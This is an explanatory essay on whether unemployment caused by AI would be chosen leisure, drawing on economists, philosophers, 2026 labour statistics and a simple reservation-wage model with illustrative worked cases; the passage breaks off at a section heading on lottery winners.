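# Would unemployment caused by AI be chosen leisure, and can people live well without jobs?

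## Why do some expect leisure from AI and others unemployment?

Artificial intelligence (AI) may come to do much of the work that people now do for pay, and writers who take this prospect seriously disagree about how people without jobs would live. Some expect that people with an assured income would be at leisure to study, travel, play games and spend time with family and friends. Others expect that, even with a good income, they would fare much like unemployed people today, who tend to be unhappier than people with jobs. The disagreement depends largely on what a job does for the person who has it. Money from elsewhere can replace a job that is mainly a source of money, but people who also get company, routine or self-respect from their jobs would lose something however rich they were.

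### The hopeful case

The expectation of leisure is much older than AI. The British economist John Maynard Keynes described it in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), published as the Great Depression was setting in. He predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high a hundred years later, which takes growth of only about 1.4% to 2.1% a year. He thought this would be enough to satisfy people's absolute needs, meaning the ones they feel whatever their neighbours have. He granted that relative needs, the wish to be better off than others, might never be satisfied. But he expected most people to turn their energies to something other than getting richer once they had met their absolute needs.

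Keynes also popularised the term "technological unemployment" for unemployment that arises when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He called this a temporary phase of maladjustment. He expected that in the long run people would share the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week.

But he worried about the transition, writing that no people could look forward to the age of leisure "without a dread" and raising the possibility of a general nervous breakdown. He thought the rich of his day, who already had independent incomes, had mostly failed to make good use of them. He also thought that for ages to come everybody would need to do some work to be contented, and that three hours a day would be enough. His fifteen-hour week was therefore partly the amount of work he thought would be good for people, and only partly an estimate of how much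 work would remain. In October 2026, with four years left in the century his forecast covered, the average week in US private-sector jobs was 34.4 hours, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026).

The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed a four-hour working day in *In Praise of Idleness* (1932). He wrote that the belief that work is a virtue came from a time when warriors and priests lived on what peasants produced and needed the peasants to think it their duty to produce it. He also argued that the First World War had shown that a modern country could keep its people in fair comfort with a small part of its workforce, since so many men and women had left productive work for the army, munitions factories and government offices.

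In Russell's best-known example, the men in a pin factory work eight hours a day and make as many pins as the world needs. Somebody then invents a way for the same men to make twice as many. A sensible world, he thought, would put everyone on a four-hour day. In the actual world, he wrote, the men still work eight hours, they make too many pins, several firms fail and half the men lose their jobs. With a hundred men, the invention frees 400 hours of work a day in either case. Shorter hours would give everybody a free afternoon, while layoffs leave fifty men with nothing to do and the other fifty as tired as before. Russell conceded that a man who has worked long hours all his life will be bored if he suddenly becomes idle, and he wanted more education, partly to give people tastes that would help them use their leisure well.

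Two recent essays apply the hope of leisure to AI. Avital Balwit, chief of staff to the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote *My last three years of work* (2024) in a personal capacity when she was 25. The magazine *Palladium* now carries it as *My Last Five Years of Work*. She expected AI to take over online work first and skilled manual work later. She expected some jobs, such as childcare, counselling and religious ministry, to last longest because customers want a human to do them. She assumed that people would have enough money, through a basic income or something similar, and asked only whether they could be as happy without work as they are now.

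Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who founded Mechanize, a company that sells automation, spend most of *Life after work* on the question that Balwit set aside. They expect full automation to push wages down, possibly below what a person needs to survive, and yet to make most people much richer. People would live on investments, rents and government payments instead of wages. Their example is Qatar, where by their figures migrants make up about 94% of the workforce, and citizens can retire at 50 on a minimum pension of more than $5,700 a month. They expect trillions of digital workers to fill the migrants' role, and they consider a tenfold rise in output a very conservative estimate. If US tax revenue rose in proportion, they calculate, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay each adult over $150,000 a year on average. That condition is doubtful, because US public pensions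 depend mainly on a tax on wages, which they expect to collapse. The money would have to come from other taxes.

Between them, the two essays contain these arguments that life without jobs would go well:

- Shame would vanish. Balwit accepts that unemployment makes people sadder, sicker and more anxious, but she suspects that much of this comes from the feeling that one ought to be working while one's peers still are. If nearly everybody lost their jobs, nobody would have failed.
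- Retirees are content. Most old people in rich countries have no job, and Balwit notes that they tend to report being happier than people of working age. She also reports that studies of retirement itself point in different directions.
- Aristocrats lived well. The landed gentry of early modern Europe worked little and filled their days with hunting, balls, letters, art and philosophy. Balwit admits that nobody surveyed their wellbeing.
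- Working hours have already fallen. They have come down over the past 150 years, and hardly anyone regrets the weekend. Balwit asks why a further fall should be harmful when the earlier ones were good.
- Child labour ended when families grew rich. Barnett and colleagues point out that farm children once worked from about the age of five, because their families could not afford otherwise. Machines made the families richer, childhood became a time for school and play, and governments outlawed most child labour. They think that people may one day look on adult labour in the same way, as superfluous or even inhumane.

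Balwit adds her own argument that people would find things worth doing. They already do many things for enjoyment, or because it matters that they in particular do them, and those reasons would remain even if AI did these things better. Balwit dances ballet, for example, although she will never be a prima ballerina, and she counsels friends although a therapist would do it better.

### The doubt

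In a short blog post, *You don't want luxury unemployment*, Chris Said (2026) argues that wealth would not make up for the loss of work. He was reacting to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which had made mass unemployment among office workers seem to him a real prospect. He starts from the finding that unemployment lowers life satisfaction by more than divorce does. If money could make up for this, he argues, most of the harm of unemployment so far should have come from lost income. He reads the research as showing that most of it did not, and that idleness and a weaker sense of purpose did more harm. He adds that unemployment appears to be harder on educated people, who usually have more savings.

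Said also addresses the argument about shame. He writes that people who choose to stop working suffer no humiliation, yet their life satisfaction also drops, though by less. He allows that these findings might not hold in the very different world that AI may create. He and Balwit disagree less than their titles suggest, since they accept much the same findings about unemployed people today. Balwit says it is unclear whether the misery is "an inherent fact of unemployment, or a contingent one", while Said thinks a good part of it is probably inherent.

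Another doubt is whether most people would share in the wealth. In *What Will Everyone Do for a Living?* (2026), the journalist Robert Kuttner retells a parable by the economist Wassily Leontief, in which the economy needs only one human worker, to flip the switch. Leontief asked who would get the wealth and what everyone else would do for a living. Kuttner answers that the new wealth is going almost entirely to a few people with fortunes of more than a hundred billion dollars. Barnett and colleagues are much more confident that the wealth would be shared. They observe that social spending in developed countries rose from less than a tenth of national output in the early 20th century to between 15% and 35% in the 21st, although the rich presumably would have liked to stop it. But during that period employers needed workers and most voters paid tax on their wages, and the trend may not continue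 without those conditions. People with neither a job nor an income would plainly be badly off. It is harder to say whether people with a secure income would live well without jobs, and Balwit and Said disagree about this.

### Who is unemployed, and what it means to live well

In ordinary speech anyone without a job may be "unemployed", but in labour statistics the word covers only people who have no job, are available for one and are looking for one. The Bureau of Labor Statistics requires specific efforts to find work in the previous four weeks, except from people who expect their employer to call them back from a layoff. People who have no job and are not looking for one, including most retirees, students and homemakers, are out of the labour force.

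In October 2026 the United States had 7.1 million unemployed people and another 105 million out of the labour force, of whom only 6.0 million told the Bureau of Labor Statistics that they wanted a job. The other 99 million include people who are too ill to work, but also many who are content without a job. The hopeful writers in effect expect people who lose their jobs to AI to become like this contented group, while the doubters expect them to remain like the 7.1 million unemployed.

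Income support is money a person receives without working for it, such as a pension or a dividend. A basic income is one kind, paid regularly to everyone, regardless of work or need. Both Balwit's assumption and the pension at 18 that Barnett and colleagues propose would require income support on a scale that no large country has tried.

Researchers measure "living well" in several ways, and a person can do well on one measure and badly on another. Life satisfaction is a person's overall rating of their life, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. Daily mood is how they feel from hour to hour. Sense of purpose is the feeling that their life has meaning or direction. A man without a job might spend a pleasant afternoon in the park and still rate his life at 4. The parent of a newborn may be exhausted all day and still feel sure the day was worthwhile. When Barnett and colleagues list games, puzzles,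 socialising and travel, they are mostly describing good daily mood, while Said is writing about life satisfaction and purpose, so both could be right about the same person.

### Three possible futures

AI could reduce paid work in more than one way, and studies of people without jobs today are more relevant to some of these ways than to others.

AI might put a minority out of work while most people keep their jobs. That minority would be in much the same position as unemployed people now, because their neighbours would still go to work and strangers would still ask them what they do. Existing studies of unemployed people would apply to them almost directly, except that income support might be more generous.

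AI might instead leave most adults without jobs. Balwit and Barnett and colleagues have this future in mind, and the argument that the shame of having no job would vanish applies fully only in this case. No industrial country has lived this way, so the evidence has to come from smaller groups, such as retirees and the leisured classes of the past, who differ from the general population in many ways besides having no job.

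Everyone might instead keep a job and work fewer hours, as Keynes and Russell hoped. People would still have colleagues, a place to go and an answer when strangers ask what they do. Evidence about shorter hours is the most relevant to this outcome, and we can learn little about it from the misery of the unemployed.

In Russell's pin factory example, the same invention can leave many people idle or shorten everyone's working day, depending on how employers and governments divide the remaining hours. Unemployment for some may also come before leisure for all. If Balwit is right that AI will replace office workers long before electricians and gardeners, a laid-off accountant could spend years without a job among people who have one, and would get no comfort in that time from the thought that everybody will be jobless eventually.

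### What AI had done to employment by late 2026

By the end of 2026 none of these futures had arrived, at least in the United States, which has some of the most detailed and recent figures. In November, unemployment was 4.0% and 61.8% of the population aged 16 and over was in the labour force, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). Employers cut a net 6,000 jobs that month, where economists had expected a gain of 86,000. The unemployment rate still fell, from 4.1% in October, because the labour force shrank by about 178,000, as Rainey (2026) explains in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*.

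Analysts read these numbers in opposite ways. Some were alarmed, but Carl Weinberg of the firm High Frequency Economics told clients that the economy was at or near full employment and had few idle people left to hire. The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that, with almost no net immigration, the average gain of 47,000 jobs a month over three months was enough to keep unemployment from rising. A single month's figure is weak evidence, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics treats a monthly change in employment as statistically significant only if it reaches about 122,000 in its survey of employers, or about 650,000 in its survey of households.

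National totals can hide what happens to smaller groups, and researchers have found signs that AI is affecting young workers. For *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (revised 2026), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen analysed payroll records of millions of US workers up to June 2026. They found no evidence of widespread job displacement across the economy. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of young people in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people, and much less because they dismissed them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present the figures as an early warning and do not claim that AI caused the gap, which shrinks when they account for education and partly opened before generative AI.

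*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), an analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, shows that unemployment has risen more since late 2022 in occupations more exposed to AI, especially among the young. As other research also finds, workers in these occupations do not leave or lose their jobs faster than before, but they take longer to find new ones. Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Aggregate or Structural?*, attribute roughly half of the fall in the US job-finding rate since mid-2023 to workers with little exposure to AI. They judge exposure to AI to be an important factor but not the dominant one.

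Two studies of new graduates reach different results, at least partly because they measure different groups and outcomes. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% among graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026, compared with either earlier summers or other groups of workers, even when it also counted graduates who wanted a job but had not been looking. Its main comparisons cover all recent graduates, so they could easily miss a fall in the most exposed subjects. Some graduates in the Census data also took worse-paid jobs in other sectors, which lowered their incomes but did not make them unemployed.

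So far, AI seems to have made it harder for some young people to start their careers, but most people who want a job still have one. In *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, the labour economist Guy Berger (2026) is reasonably confident that AI will not cause persistent mass unemployment, which he defines as joblessness at least as bad as in 2009 to 2013 and longer-lasting. He does expect years, and probably decades, of disruption that will often be very unpleasant for the workers affected, with falling wages and costly moves to new occupations. He also asks anyone who predicts both explosive growth and mass unemployment what people would do with all the extra output.

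## Would people left without work by AI have chosen it?

Someone who gives up a job because they can afford to gains free time, while someone whose job disappears loses something, even if they both then spend their days the same way. The end of work would be freedom only for people who wanted to stop, though Balwit and other hopeful writers describe it as a kind of freedom. Whether people left without work by AI would have chosen to stop depends on how much income support they have, what jobs still pay and whether anyone will hire them. A small model of the choice shows how these factors interact.

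### What makes a job worth taking

Suppose a person receives y dollars a year in income support whether or not they work, and could have a full-time job that pays w. Economists often assume that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income (ln), so a 10% rise is worth the same at any income. For example, an extra $2,000 matters as much to a person on $20,000 as an extra $15,000 does to a person on $150,000. On this assumption, the job's pay, which raises the person's income from y to y + w, is worth ln(y + w) − ln(y).

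The job also costs the person free time. Call that cost d. And it brings non-money benefits such as company, routine and status. Call those m, and measure both in the same units as the value of the pay. The person takes the job if

ln(y + w) − ln(y) > d − m

The left side is the logarithm of (y + w)/y, so the job has to multiply the person's income by more than e^(d − m). Solving for w gives the reservation wage, the lowest pay for which the person would take the job:

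reservation wage = y(e^(d − m) − 1)

The reservation wage rises in proportion to income support because of the income effect, the tendency of people to work less as they become richer. The reservation wage falls as the non-money benefits grow, and if m is larger than d it is negative, so the person would do the job without pay.

In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, the economists Korinek and Juelfs (2022) use a more general version, in which people choose how many hours to work and need a minimum income to survive. They distinguish people who work because they could not survive on their other income from people who could survive without a job but choose to work. In this version too, a higher income from other sources raises the pay a person requires, until it is best for them to stop working.

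### Ruth and Omar

These figures are illustrative, not estimates. Ruth has a d − m of 0.4, so she works only if a job raises her income by at least 49%. She receives $20,000 in income support and has a job that pays $50,000. Her reservation wage is about $9,800, so she is glad to have the job. Three things could happen to her.

If her income support rose to $150,000 while the job stayed open, her reservation wage would rise to about $73,800, more than the job pays, and she would quit. She would be far better off, and she could have kept the job.

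Her income support could stay at $20,000 while AI cuts the pay for her work to $5,000. The job would now raise her income by only 25%, so she stops working. She is much worse off, because her old life, with $70,000 and a full-time job, was worth as much to her as having about $46,900 and no job, and she now has $20,000.

Or the $50,000 job could still exist, but nobody would hire her for it. She would again have $20,000 and no job, and be as badly off as when her pay collapsed.

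Omar enjoys his work more, and his d − m is only 0.1. With $150,000 of income support, his reservation wage is about $15,800. He would keep a $50,000 job, but if AI cut his pay to $5,000, he would stop working and live comfortably on the $150,000.

| Person and situation | Income support | Job on offer | Reservation wage | Would they have left the old $50,000 job? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, with generous support | $150,000 | $50,000 | $73,800 | Yes |
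| Ruth, after her pay collapses | $20,000 | $5,000 | $9,800 | No |
| Ruth, when nobody will hire her | $20,000 | None | $9,800 | No |
| Omar, after his pay collapses | $150,000 | $5,000 | $15,800 | No |

The last column shows whether each person would have left if their old job had still been available at the old pay, which is a reasonable test of whether they chose to be without work. Ruth passes only when she becomes rich and the job remains. Omar fails even though he is rich and turned down the only job he could get.

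Labour statistics do not separate these cases. Ruth would count as out of the labour force whether she retired on $150,000 or gave up looking for work and lived on $20,000. She would count as unemployed only while she kept looking.

The test has a weakness in Omar's case. His $150,000 may exist only because AI does the work that people used to do, so he could perhaps never have had both the money and the old job. Suppose he used to have $20,000 of income support and the $50,000 job. Together they were worth as much to him as about $63,300 without work, so the change left him much better off. He should not want to go back to the old world, but he should want his job back if he could keep the $150,000. It seems fair to say that he gained from the change but did not choose to stop working.

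The model also leaves out that m may depend on what other people do, since a job may give less status once few people have one. And it doesn't show how many people resemble Ruth and how many resemble Omar. Some of the best evidence on that comes from lottery winners.

### The dispute over involuntary unemployment

Economists argued for decades about whether unemployment is ever involuntary, and their positions lead to different conclusions about Ruth. The modern argument starts with Keynes's *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936). Keynes accepted that some people are between jobs, and that others are voluntarily unemployed because they refuse, or are unable, to accept a wage equal to the value of what they produce, whether the reason is laws, union agreements or "mere human obstinacy". He added a third group, people who are involuntarily unemployed.

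Keynes defined involuntary unemployment by supposing that prices rise a little while money wages stay the same, so that real pay falls slightly. If employers would then hire more people, and more people would still be willing to work, there was involuntary unemployment before the price rise. These extra workers would accept slightly less than the going real wage, so they must have been willing to work for the going wage too, yet they had no job. Keynes thought this was plainly the situation in the United States in 1932. Workers had not become more stubborn or less productive in the Depression, so he did not believe that their demands could explain why so many were out of work.

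Keynes's definition of involuntary unemployment covers Ruth when nobody will hire her for the $50,000 job. It probably does not cover her when her pay collapses, because he explicitly excluded people who do not choose to work for less than a certain real reward. If AI has reduced the value of her work to $5,000 and she refuses to work for that, she is voluntarily unemployed in his terms, or has left the labour force. He had in mind depressions, in which workers are as productive as ever but employers cannot sell what they make, rather than workers who have lost their economic value.

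The economist Robert Lucas rejected the distinction between voluntary and involuntary unemployment in a 1978 essay, which *Lucas on Involuntary Unemployment* (De Vroey 2003) quotes and criticises at length. Lucas granted that nobody volunteers to lose a good job. But he held that an unemployed worker can always find some job at once, and that "however miserable one's current work options, one can always choose to accept them". He concluded that all unemployment is partly voluntary and partly involuntary, and he saw no way, even in principle, to sort the unemployed into one group or the other. In effect, he held that Ruth could always find a $5,000 job somewhere and would be declining it.

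De Vroey, a historian of economics, replies that people are involuntarily unemployed when the going wage is above their reservation wage, the lowest they would accept, and they still have no work. He calls this "forced leisure" as opposed to "chosen leisure". He traces Lucas's mistake to the assumption that markets always match buyers with sellers, and argues that people can make sensible plans and still be unable to carry them out. He concedes that neither Keynes nor his followers convincingly explained how such unemployment could last.

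De Vroey also thinks that Lucas uses the word "voluntary" too broadly. On a strict view, a thief who knew the odds of being caught is in prison voluntarily, and a heavy smoker is voluntarily ill. Few people talk this way, because they limit what a person is responsible for. His example is an ageing skilled worker in a declining trade whose firm goes bankrupt. Whether the worker's unemployment counts as involuntary depends on how far back we hold him responsible for choices he made when young. Aristotle, whom De Vroey cites, treated acts done in ignorance and later regretted as involuntary. On that view, a person who trained as an accountant before anyone expected AI to do accounts has a good claim not to have chosen unemployment.

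In *On Theories of Unemployment*, his presidential address to the American Economic Association, Robert Solow (1980) said he believed that "what looks like involuntary unemployment is involuntary unemployment", and he looked for reasons why wages do not fall until everyone has work. One was a social norm that discourages unemployed workers from offering to do somebody else's job for less, which they rarely do. He asked his audience of professors how they would feel if a colleague from a less desirable department offered to teach their courses more cheaply. This norm protects workers from being undercut by each other, but it gives them little protection from AI, since companies that sell software don't follow it.

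In *Involuntary Unemployment, the Mind-Body Problem, and Rubbernecking* (Uneasy Money, 2021), the economist David Glasner compares the unemployed to drivers in a traffic jam. Some drivers slow down to look at an accident beside the road, and everybody behind them has to slow down too. The drivers behind can still press the accelerator, but that will not get them home sooner. Similarly, a worker who offers to take less pay will not save his job if the firm needs to produce much less. The economist Nick Rowe replied with the example of a queue, in which a fixed number of jobs go each morning to whoever arrives first. Any one person can get a job by coming earlier, so each person's unemployment looks voluntary, but they cannot all get jobs this way. If AI left a limited number of jobs that only people can do, trying harder could help one person get a job but would not reduce the number of people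 without one.

### What unhappiness can and cannot prove

Data on wellbeing seem to offer a way to settle the dispute. In *Unhappiness and Unemployment* (1994), the economists Andrew Clark and Andrew Oswald compared the mental wellbeing of unemployed and employed people in Britain. The unemployed had much worse wellbeing, which Clark and Oswald took as evidence against the view that people choose unemployment. If people had chosen it for the benefits and free time, they should not be so unhappy.

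This is strong evidence against the idea that most unemployed people are enjoying a holiday. They do not look like Ruth on $150,000. But it does not answer Lucas, who never supposed that they were happy. After her pay collapsed, Ruth would be less happy than before, and she would still turn down the $5,000 job because taking it would make her unhappier. To show that she had no choice, we would have to compare her with herself in the best job she could actually get, not with people who have the jobs she wants. Comparing different people can also mislead if unhappy people lose their jobs more often, so following the same people over time is a better way to measure the loss.

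For AI, though, the finding matters more than Lucas's objection. People who lose good jobs to AI and turn down very bad ones may have chosen unemployment in his sense, but they wanted their old jobs, and losing them is likely to reduce their wellbeing.

### When no alternative is acceptable

The philosopher Serena Olsaretti (2009), in *The free market, force and choice*, distinguishes freedom from voluntariness. Colburn (2008), in *The Concept of Voluntariness*, retells two of her examples that show the difference. Daisy lives in a city surrounded by desert. She wants to leave and is free to, since nobody would stop her, but she stays because she would die on the way, so her staying is not voluntary. Wendy's city has an impenetrable fence around it, so she is not free to leave, but she stays voluntarily because she likes the place and has no wish to go.

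On Olsaretti's account, a choice is non-voluntary if the person makes it because they have no acceptable alternative. She uses an objective standard of acceptability, based on wellbeing. Under a subjective standard, a guest who found every drink except champagne unacceptable would be making a non-voluntary choice by drinking it. The person's reason also matters. Bornschein (2022), in *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?*, explains that someone who would starve without a particular job still does it voluntarily if they would have taken it anyway.

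Colburn proposed two refinements. The first is that voluntariness depends on the options a person believes they have, so a bank manager who opens the safe for a robber with an empty gun acts non-voluntarily if she thinks the gun is loaded. The second is that only serious harm to oneself should make an option unacceptable. Otherwise, a swimmer who saves a drowning baby because letting it die would be unacceptable would count as acting non-voluntarily. In *The Concept of Voluntariness*, a reply to Colburn, Olsaretti accepted the first refinement but rejected the second.

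Many people in a fully automated economy might be out of work voluntarily. If Ruth has $150,000 and would have quit anyway, it makes little difference to her that AI has abolished her job. She is no longer free to work, but she is still out of work by choice. The hopeful case is strongest for people like her, who would have stopped working regardless.

Omar's case is harder to classify. He can choose between $150,000 with free time and $155,000 with a full-time job. Both options are acceptable by any ordinary standard of wellbeing, and Colburn adds that an option does not become unacceptable merely because another is much better. On Olsaretti's account, Omar is therefore out of work voluntarily, although he would have kept his old job. Her account concerns whether a person's remaining options are good enough, while asking whether they would have kept their old job shows whether they have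 lost something they valued. A generous basic income would do much to make joblessness voluntary in Olsaretti's sense, but it would not bring Omar's job back. One could object that a life without purpose or company is itself below an acceptable standard, but whether joblessness leads to such a life depends on how much people lose along with their jobs.

Anthony de Jasay, in Econlib's *Trying the Free Market. Part II*, objects that under Olsaretti's account people can be forced without anybody forcing them. Olsaretti does treat a man who hands over his money at gunpoint and a worker who takes any wage to avoid severe hardship as alike in the respect that matters, since neither has an acceptable alternative. Jasay's objection has some force in deciding whom to blame, because an employer who stops paying for work that AI does more cheaply has not threatened anyone, but it has less in deciding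 whether people wanted the life they have.

Bornschein accepts Olsaretti's account for the sake of argument but denies that it obliges libertarians, who give near-absolute weight to self-ownership and property, to support a safety net. Libertarians hold that nobody may interfere with a person without that person's voluntary consent. They count taxing someone to support the poor as interference, but not leaving someone poor, however reprehensible that may be. So people can agree that many of those without work did not choose it and still disagree about what others owe them.

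### Will there be jobs worth keeping?

Which of the cases becomes common depends on what happens to wages. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (January 2025), Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote *Life after work*, guessed that there was about a 1 in 3 chance that by 2045 human wages would fall below what a person needs to survive, and a 2 in 3 chance that they would by 2125. He used AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean technology that can replace human workers in every task.

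He uses a standard formula for output, Y = A·L^a·K^b, where L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and A is the level of technology. In a competitive market the wage equals the extra output from one more worker, which is a·A·L^(a−1)·K^b. Because a is less than 1, the wage falls as L grows, unless capital or technology grows too. An AI that can do any job is in effect an additional worker, and companies could add such workers much faster than they could build capital such as railways.

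As an illustration with made-up values, suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and the exponent on land is 0.1. If AI multiplied the labour supply by ten and nothing else changed, wages would fall by 60%. If capital also grew tenfold, they would still fall by 21%, because the amount of land is fixed. Better technology could make up for that, and Barnett thinks it plausible that it will for many years, but he does not expect it to do so forever. Even 1% annual productivity growth would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, which he takes to be physically impossible. Once technology stops improving, the scarcity of land and energy would push wages down. In the past, wages could not stay below what workers needed to live on, because workers would die and labour would become scarce. AI workers could get by on less, so wages could stay below what people need to live on.

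A common argument that people will still have jobs relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Barnett accepts the principle but points out that it doesn't determine how large the human's share will be, so people may always be able to find a job but not earn enough from it to buy food.

Some critics reply that AI is better described as capital than as labour, and that more capital has raised wages throughout the industrial era. They add that AI will replace people unevenly, so people will long remain useful as supervisors, owners and founders of businesses. This reply is convincing while some valuable tasks still need a person. It is weaker against Barnett's long-run argument, because a machine that can do every task competes with workers whether economists call it capital or labour. Korinek and Juelfs reach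 a similar view with a simpler argument. An employer won't pay a person more to do a job than it would cost to have a machine do it, so the most a person can earn from the job falls as machines get cheaper. If it cost $1 billion to replace a worker who needs $1,000 to live on, and that cost halved every two years, the machine would be cheaper than the worker after about 40 years.

Barnett, like Korinek and Juelfs, allows for an exception where customers want a human. Korinek and Juelfs call such work "nostalgic jobs" and mention priests and judges. These jobs would keep wages up only if people can tell a human from a machine, still prefer the human when the machine is better, and have enough income to pay for that preference.

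Barnett's forecast is about wages, not welfare, so it is compatible with the hopeful view in *Life after work*. His probabilities are guesses, since the formula explains why wages might fall but does not yield the 1 in 3. If he is right, both Ruth and Omar will be out of work, and an observer could not tell from their behaviour that only one of them would have wanted to be.

The economist Tyler Cowen, by contrast, does not foresee mass unemployment. In a July 2026 talk at Google DeepMind, published in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World* (Cowen, 2026), he said that many jobs still require humans and that comparative advantage will continue to give people work. He thinks total leisure will probably rise, but not soon. For now he is working harder because of AI. He thinks people who learn to use it early, even horse and dog trainers, get ahead of those who wait. Economists call this a substitution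 effect: when an hour of work brings a larger reward, people give up more by taking an hour off. It works against the income effect that would lead Ruth to quit.

Cowen expects people to work intensely for years and then take a long "leisure dividend", much as they already do with retirement. He is 64 and does not expect to see the dividend himself unless AI greatly extends his life. If he is right, most people who stop working will still have a job open to them, so most of the new leisure will be chosen. Cowen and Barnett disagree mainly about how long people will remain useful. Current labour market data can't show who is right, because neither expects wages to have collapsed by now.

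### Forty per cent unemployment or a three-day week

Alex Tabarrok, who writes the blog Marginal Revolution with Cowen, thinks people picture a future with less work in the wrong way. In his 2026 post *AI, Unemployment and Work*, he asks readers to imagine that AI will cause 40% unemployment, which sounds catastrophic, and then that it will bring a three-day week, which sounds wonderful. Both cut total work by about the same amount. A hundred people who work 40 hours each supply 4,000 hours a week. If the economy needs only 2,400, then 60 people could work 40 hours while 40 have no job, or all hundred could work 24 hours. As in Russell's pin factory, the outcome depends on who gets the free time.

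Tabarrok argues that the happier version can happen because it has happened before. In 1870 Americans with jobs worked nearly 3,000 hours a year, and now they work about 1,800. That 40% fall did not produce 40% unemployment. Childhood and retirement also became longer, so the share of a lifetime spent working fell from about 30% to about 10%. He sees no reason this could not happen again, and suggests that governments declare an "AI dividend" and create more holidays.

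The arithmetic is right, but people's lives can differ even when the total hours are the same, because only those who keep a job keep its non-money benefits. The arithmetic also leaves out who decides how the hours are shared. Ruth cannot usually tell her employer that she would like to work 24 hours a week instead of 40. The employer pays to train each worker, and often to insure them, so 60 full-time workers tend to cost less than a hundred part-time ones. Work is also hard to share between occupations. If AI takes over accounting but not plumbing, an accountant cannot take over two days of a plumber's week without learning the trade.

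The history of the working week is less reassuring on this point than Tabarrok's totals suggest. Wake Forest University's *3 ways AI can smooth our inevitable move to a four-day workweek* (2024) cites the economist Robert Whaples, who has traced the American working week's fall from more than 70 hours to the 40 that followed from the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938. So a law helped to set the present week, which has changed little in the 85 years since, even though people have become much richer.

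Employers do not seem to be giving workers back the hours that AI saves either. *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says* (Lichtenberg, 2026), a *Fortune* interview with Tabarrok, compares his argument with what executives had told the magazine. The chief technology officer of the data company Dun & Bradstreet said that a task that used to take eight hours now takes two, so he can get 20 hours' worth of work done. These remarks come from a few executives, not a survey, but they fit Cowen's expectation that people will work harder at first. Tabarrok replied that people will have to figure out how to work less, whether through shorter days, blocks of time off or earlier retirement.

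He adds that we have more control over how work is distributed than over how AI changes the total amount of work. That is probably true of governments, which can legislate for holidays and a shorter week, but much less true of a single worker. A jobless person who would gladly have worked three days a week has not chosen to be out of work.

### When should a state encourage work?

Korinek and Juelfs mostly agree that if people can choose freely, a government should give them money and let them decide whether to work. They imagine a planner who can assign work and income at will to maximize total wellbeing. As machines produce more, the planner first lets people stop working if their work is worth least and they enjoy it least, because they value an hour of leisure as much as anyone else does and the economy loses little when they stop. Current welfare systems often do the reverse and push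 people with low earning power to take jobs.

They also calculate how much money would make up for a lost job. Ruth would need about $26,900 a year on top of her $20,000 to be as well off as she was with her $50,000 job. This is much less than her pay because she also gains free time. Someone who finds a job slightly more pleasant than free time, with a d − m of −0.1, would need about $57,400, more than the job paid. Some people may value their work so highly that no sum is enough. Korinek and Juelfs conclude that such people should keep working however rich society becomes, even if what they produce is worth nothing.

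They suspect there are few such people, and cite a Gallup finding that nearly 85% of employees worldwide, and 65% in the United States, are not engaged at work. This is weak evidence for their claim, because an employee can be bored by the work and still depend on the job for company and a reason to get up.

On Korinek and Juelfs's account, the state has a reason to encourage work only where people's own decisions go wrong, which can happen in two ways. First, a person's work may benefit others in ways that pay does not reflect. Colleagues keep each other company, and a society in which people have satisfactory jobs may be more stable. Second, people may misjudge what work does for themselves. Korinek and Juelfs describe someone who spends the days in loneliness and would be happier with a job that provided a schedule and some contact. The right subsidy is the sum of the benefits to others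 and the benefits the worker overlooks, divided by the value to the worker of an extra dollar. An extra dollar matters less to people as they become richer, so it takes a larger subsidy to have the same effect.

Both problems can also lead people to work too much. Commuters slow each other down, and a person who works long hours for status lowers the status of others. Somebody may also believe that work is essential to their happiness when they would be happier with their family. In such cases the same formula implies a tax on work.

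Suppose Ruth is really like Omar, and work does her much more good than she realises. Her true d − m is 0.1, but she acts as if it were 0.4. When her income support rises to $150,000, she quits her $50,000 job and passes the test for having chosen not to work. Yet judged by her true d − m, quitting leaves her worse off by the equivalent of about $31,000 a year. A subsidy of about $23,800 a year, raising her pay to about $73,800, would have been just enough to keep her in the job.

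Korinek and Juelfs nevertheless oppose making income support conditional on work once AI has made human labour economically redundant. People disagree about which benefits of work are real, so a work requirement would let some citizens impose their view of a good life on others. There may also be better ways to provide company and structure than making people do jobs that nobody needs. Korinek and Juelfs would accept support for jobs during the transition for people who want to work, and they hope that society will come to see the end of work as a well-earned retirement. Their recommendation is sound if most people judge their own interests well, or if new institutions can provide what jobs used to. The case for encouraging work would be much stronger if many people would quit and then find, like the mistaken Ruth, that they had given up more than they realised.

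## Do people stop working when they can afford to?

Lottery winners are close to a test of whether most people resemble Ruth, who quits once she is rich, or Omar, who would rather keep his job. They get richer by luck and can stay in their jobs if they want to. Most of them keep working, and those who respond to the money mostly work somewhat less. Experiments that give people a monthly income have had similar results, though the sums are smaller.

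### Lottery winners

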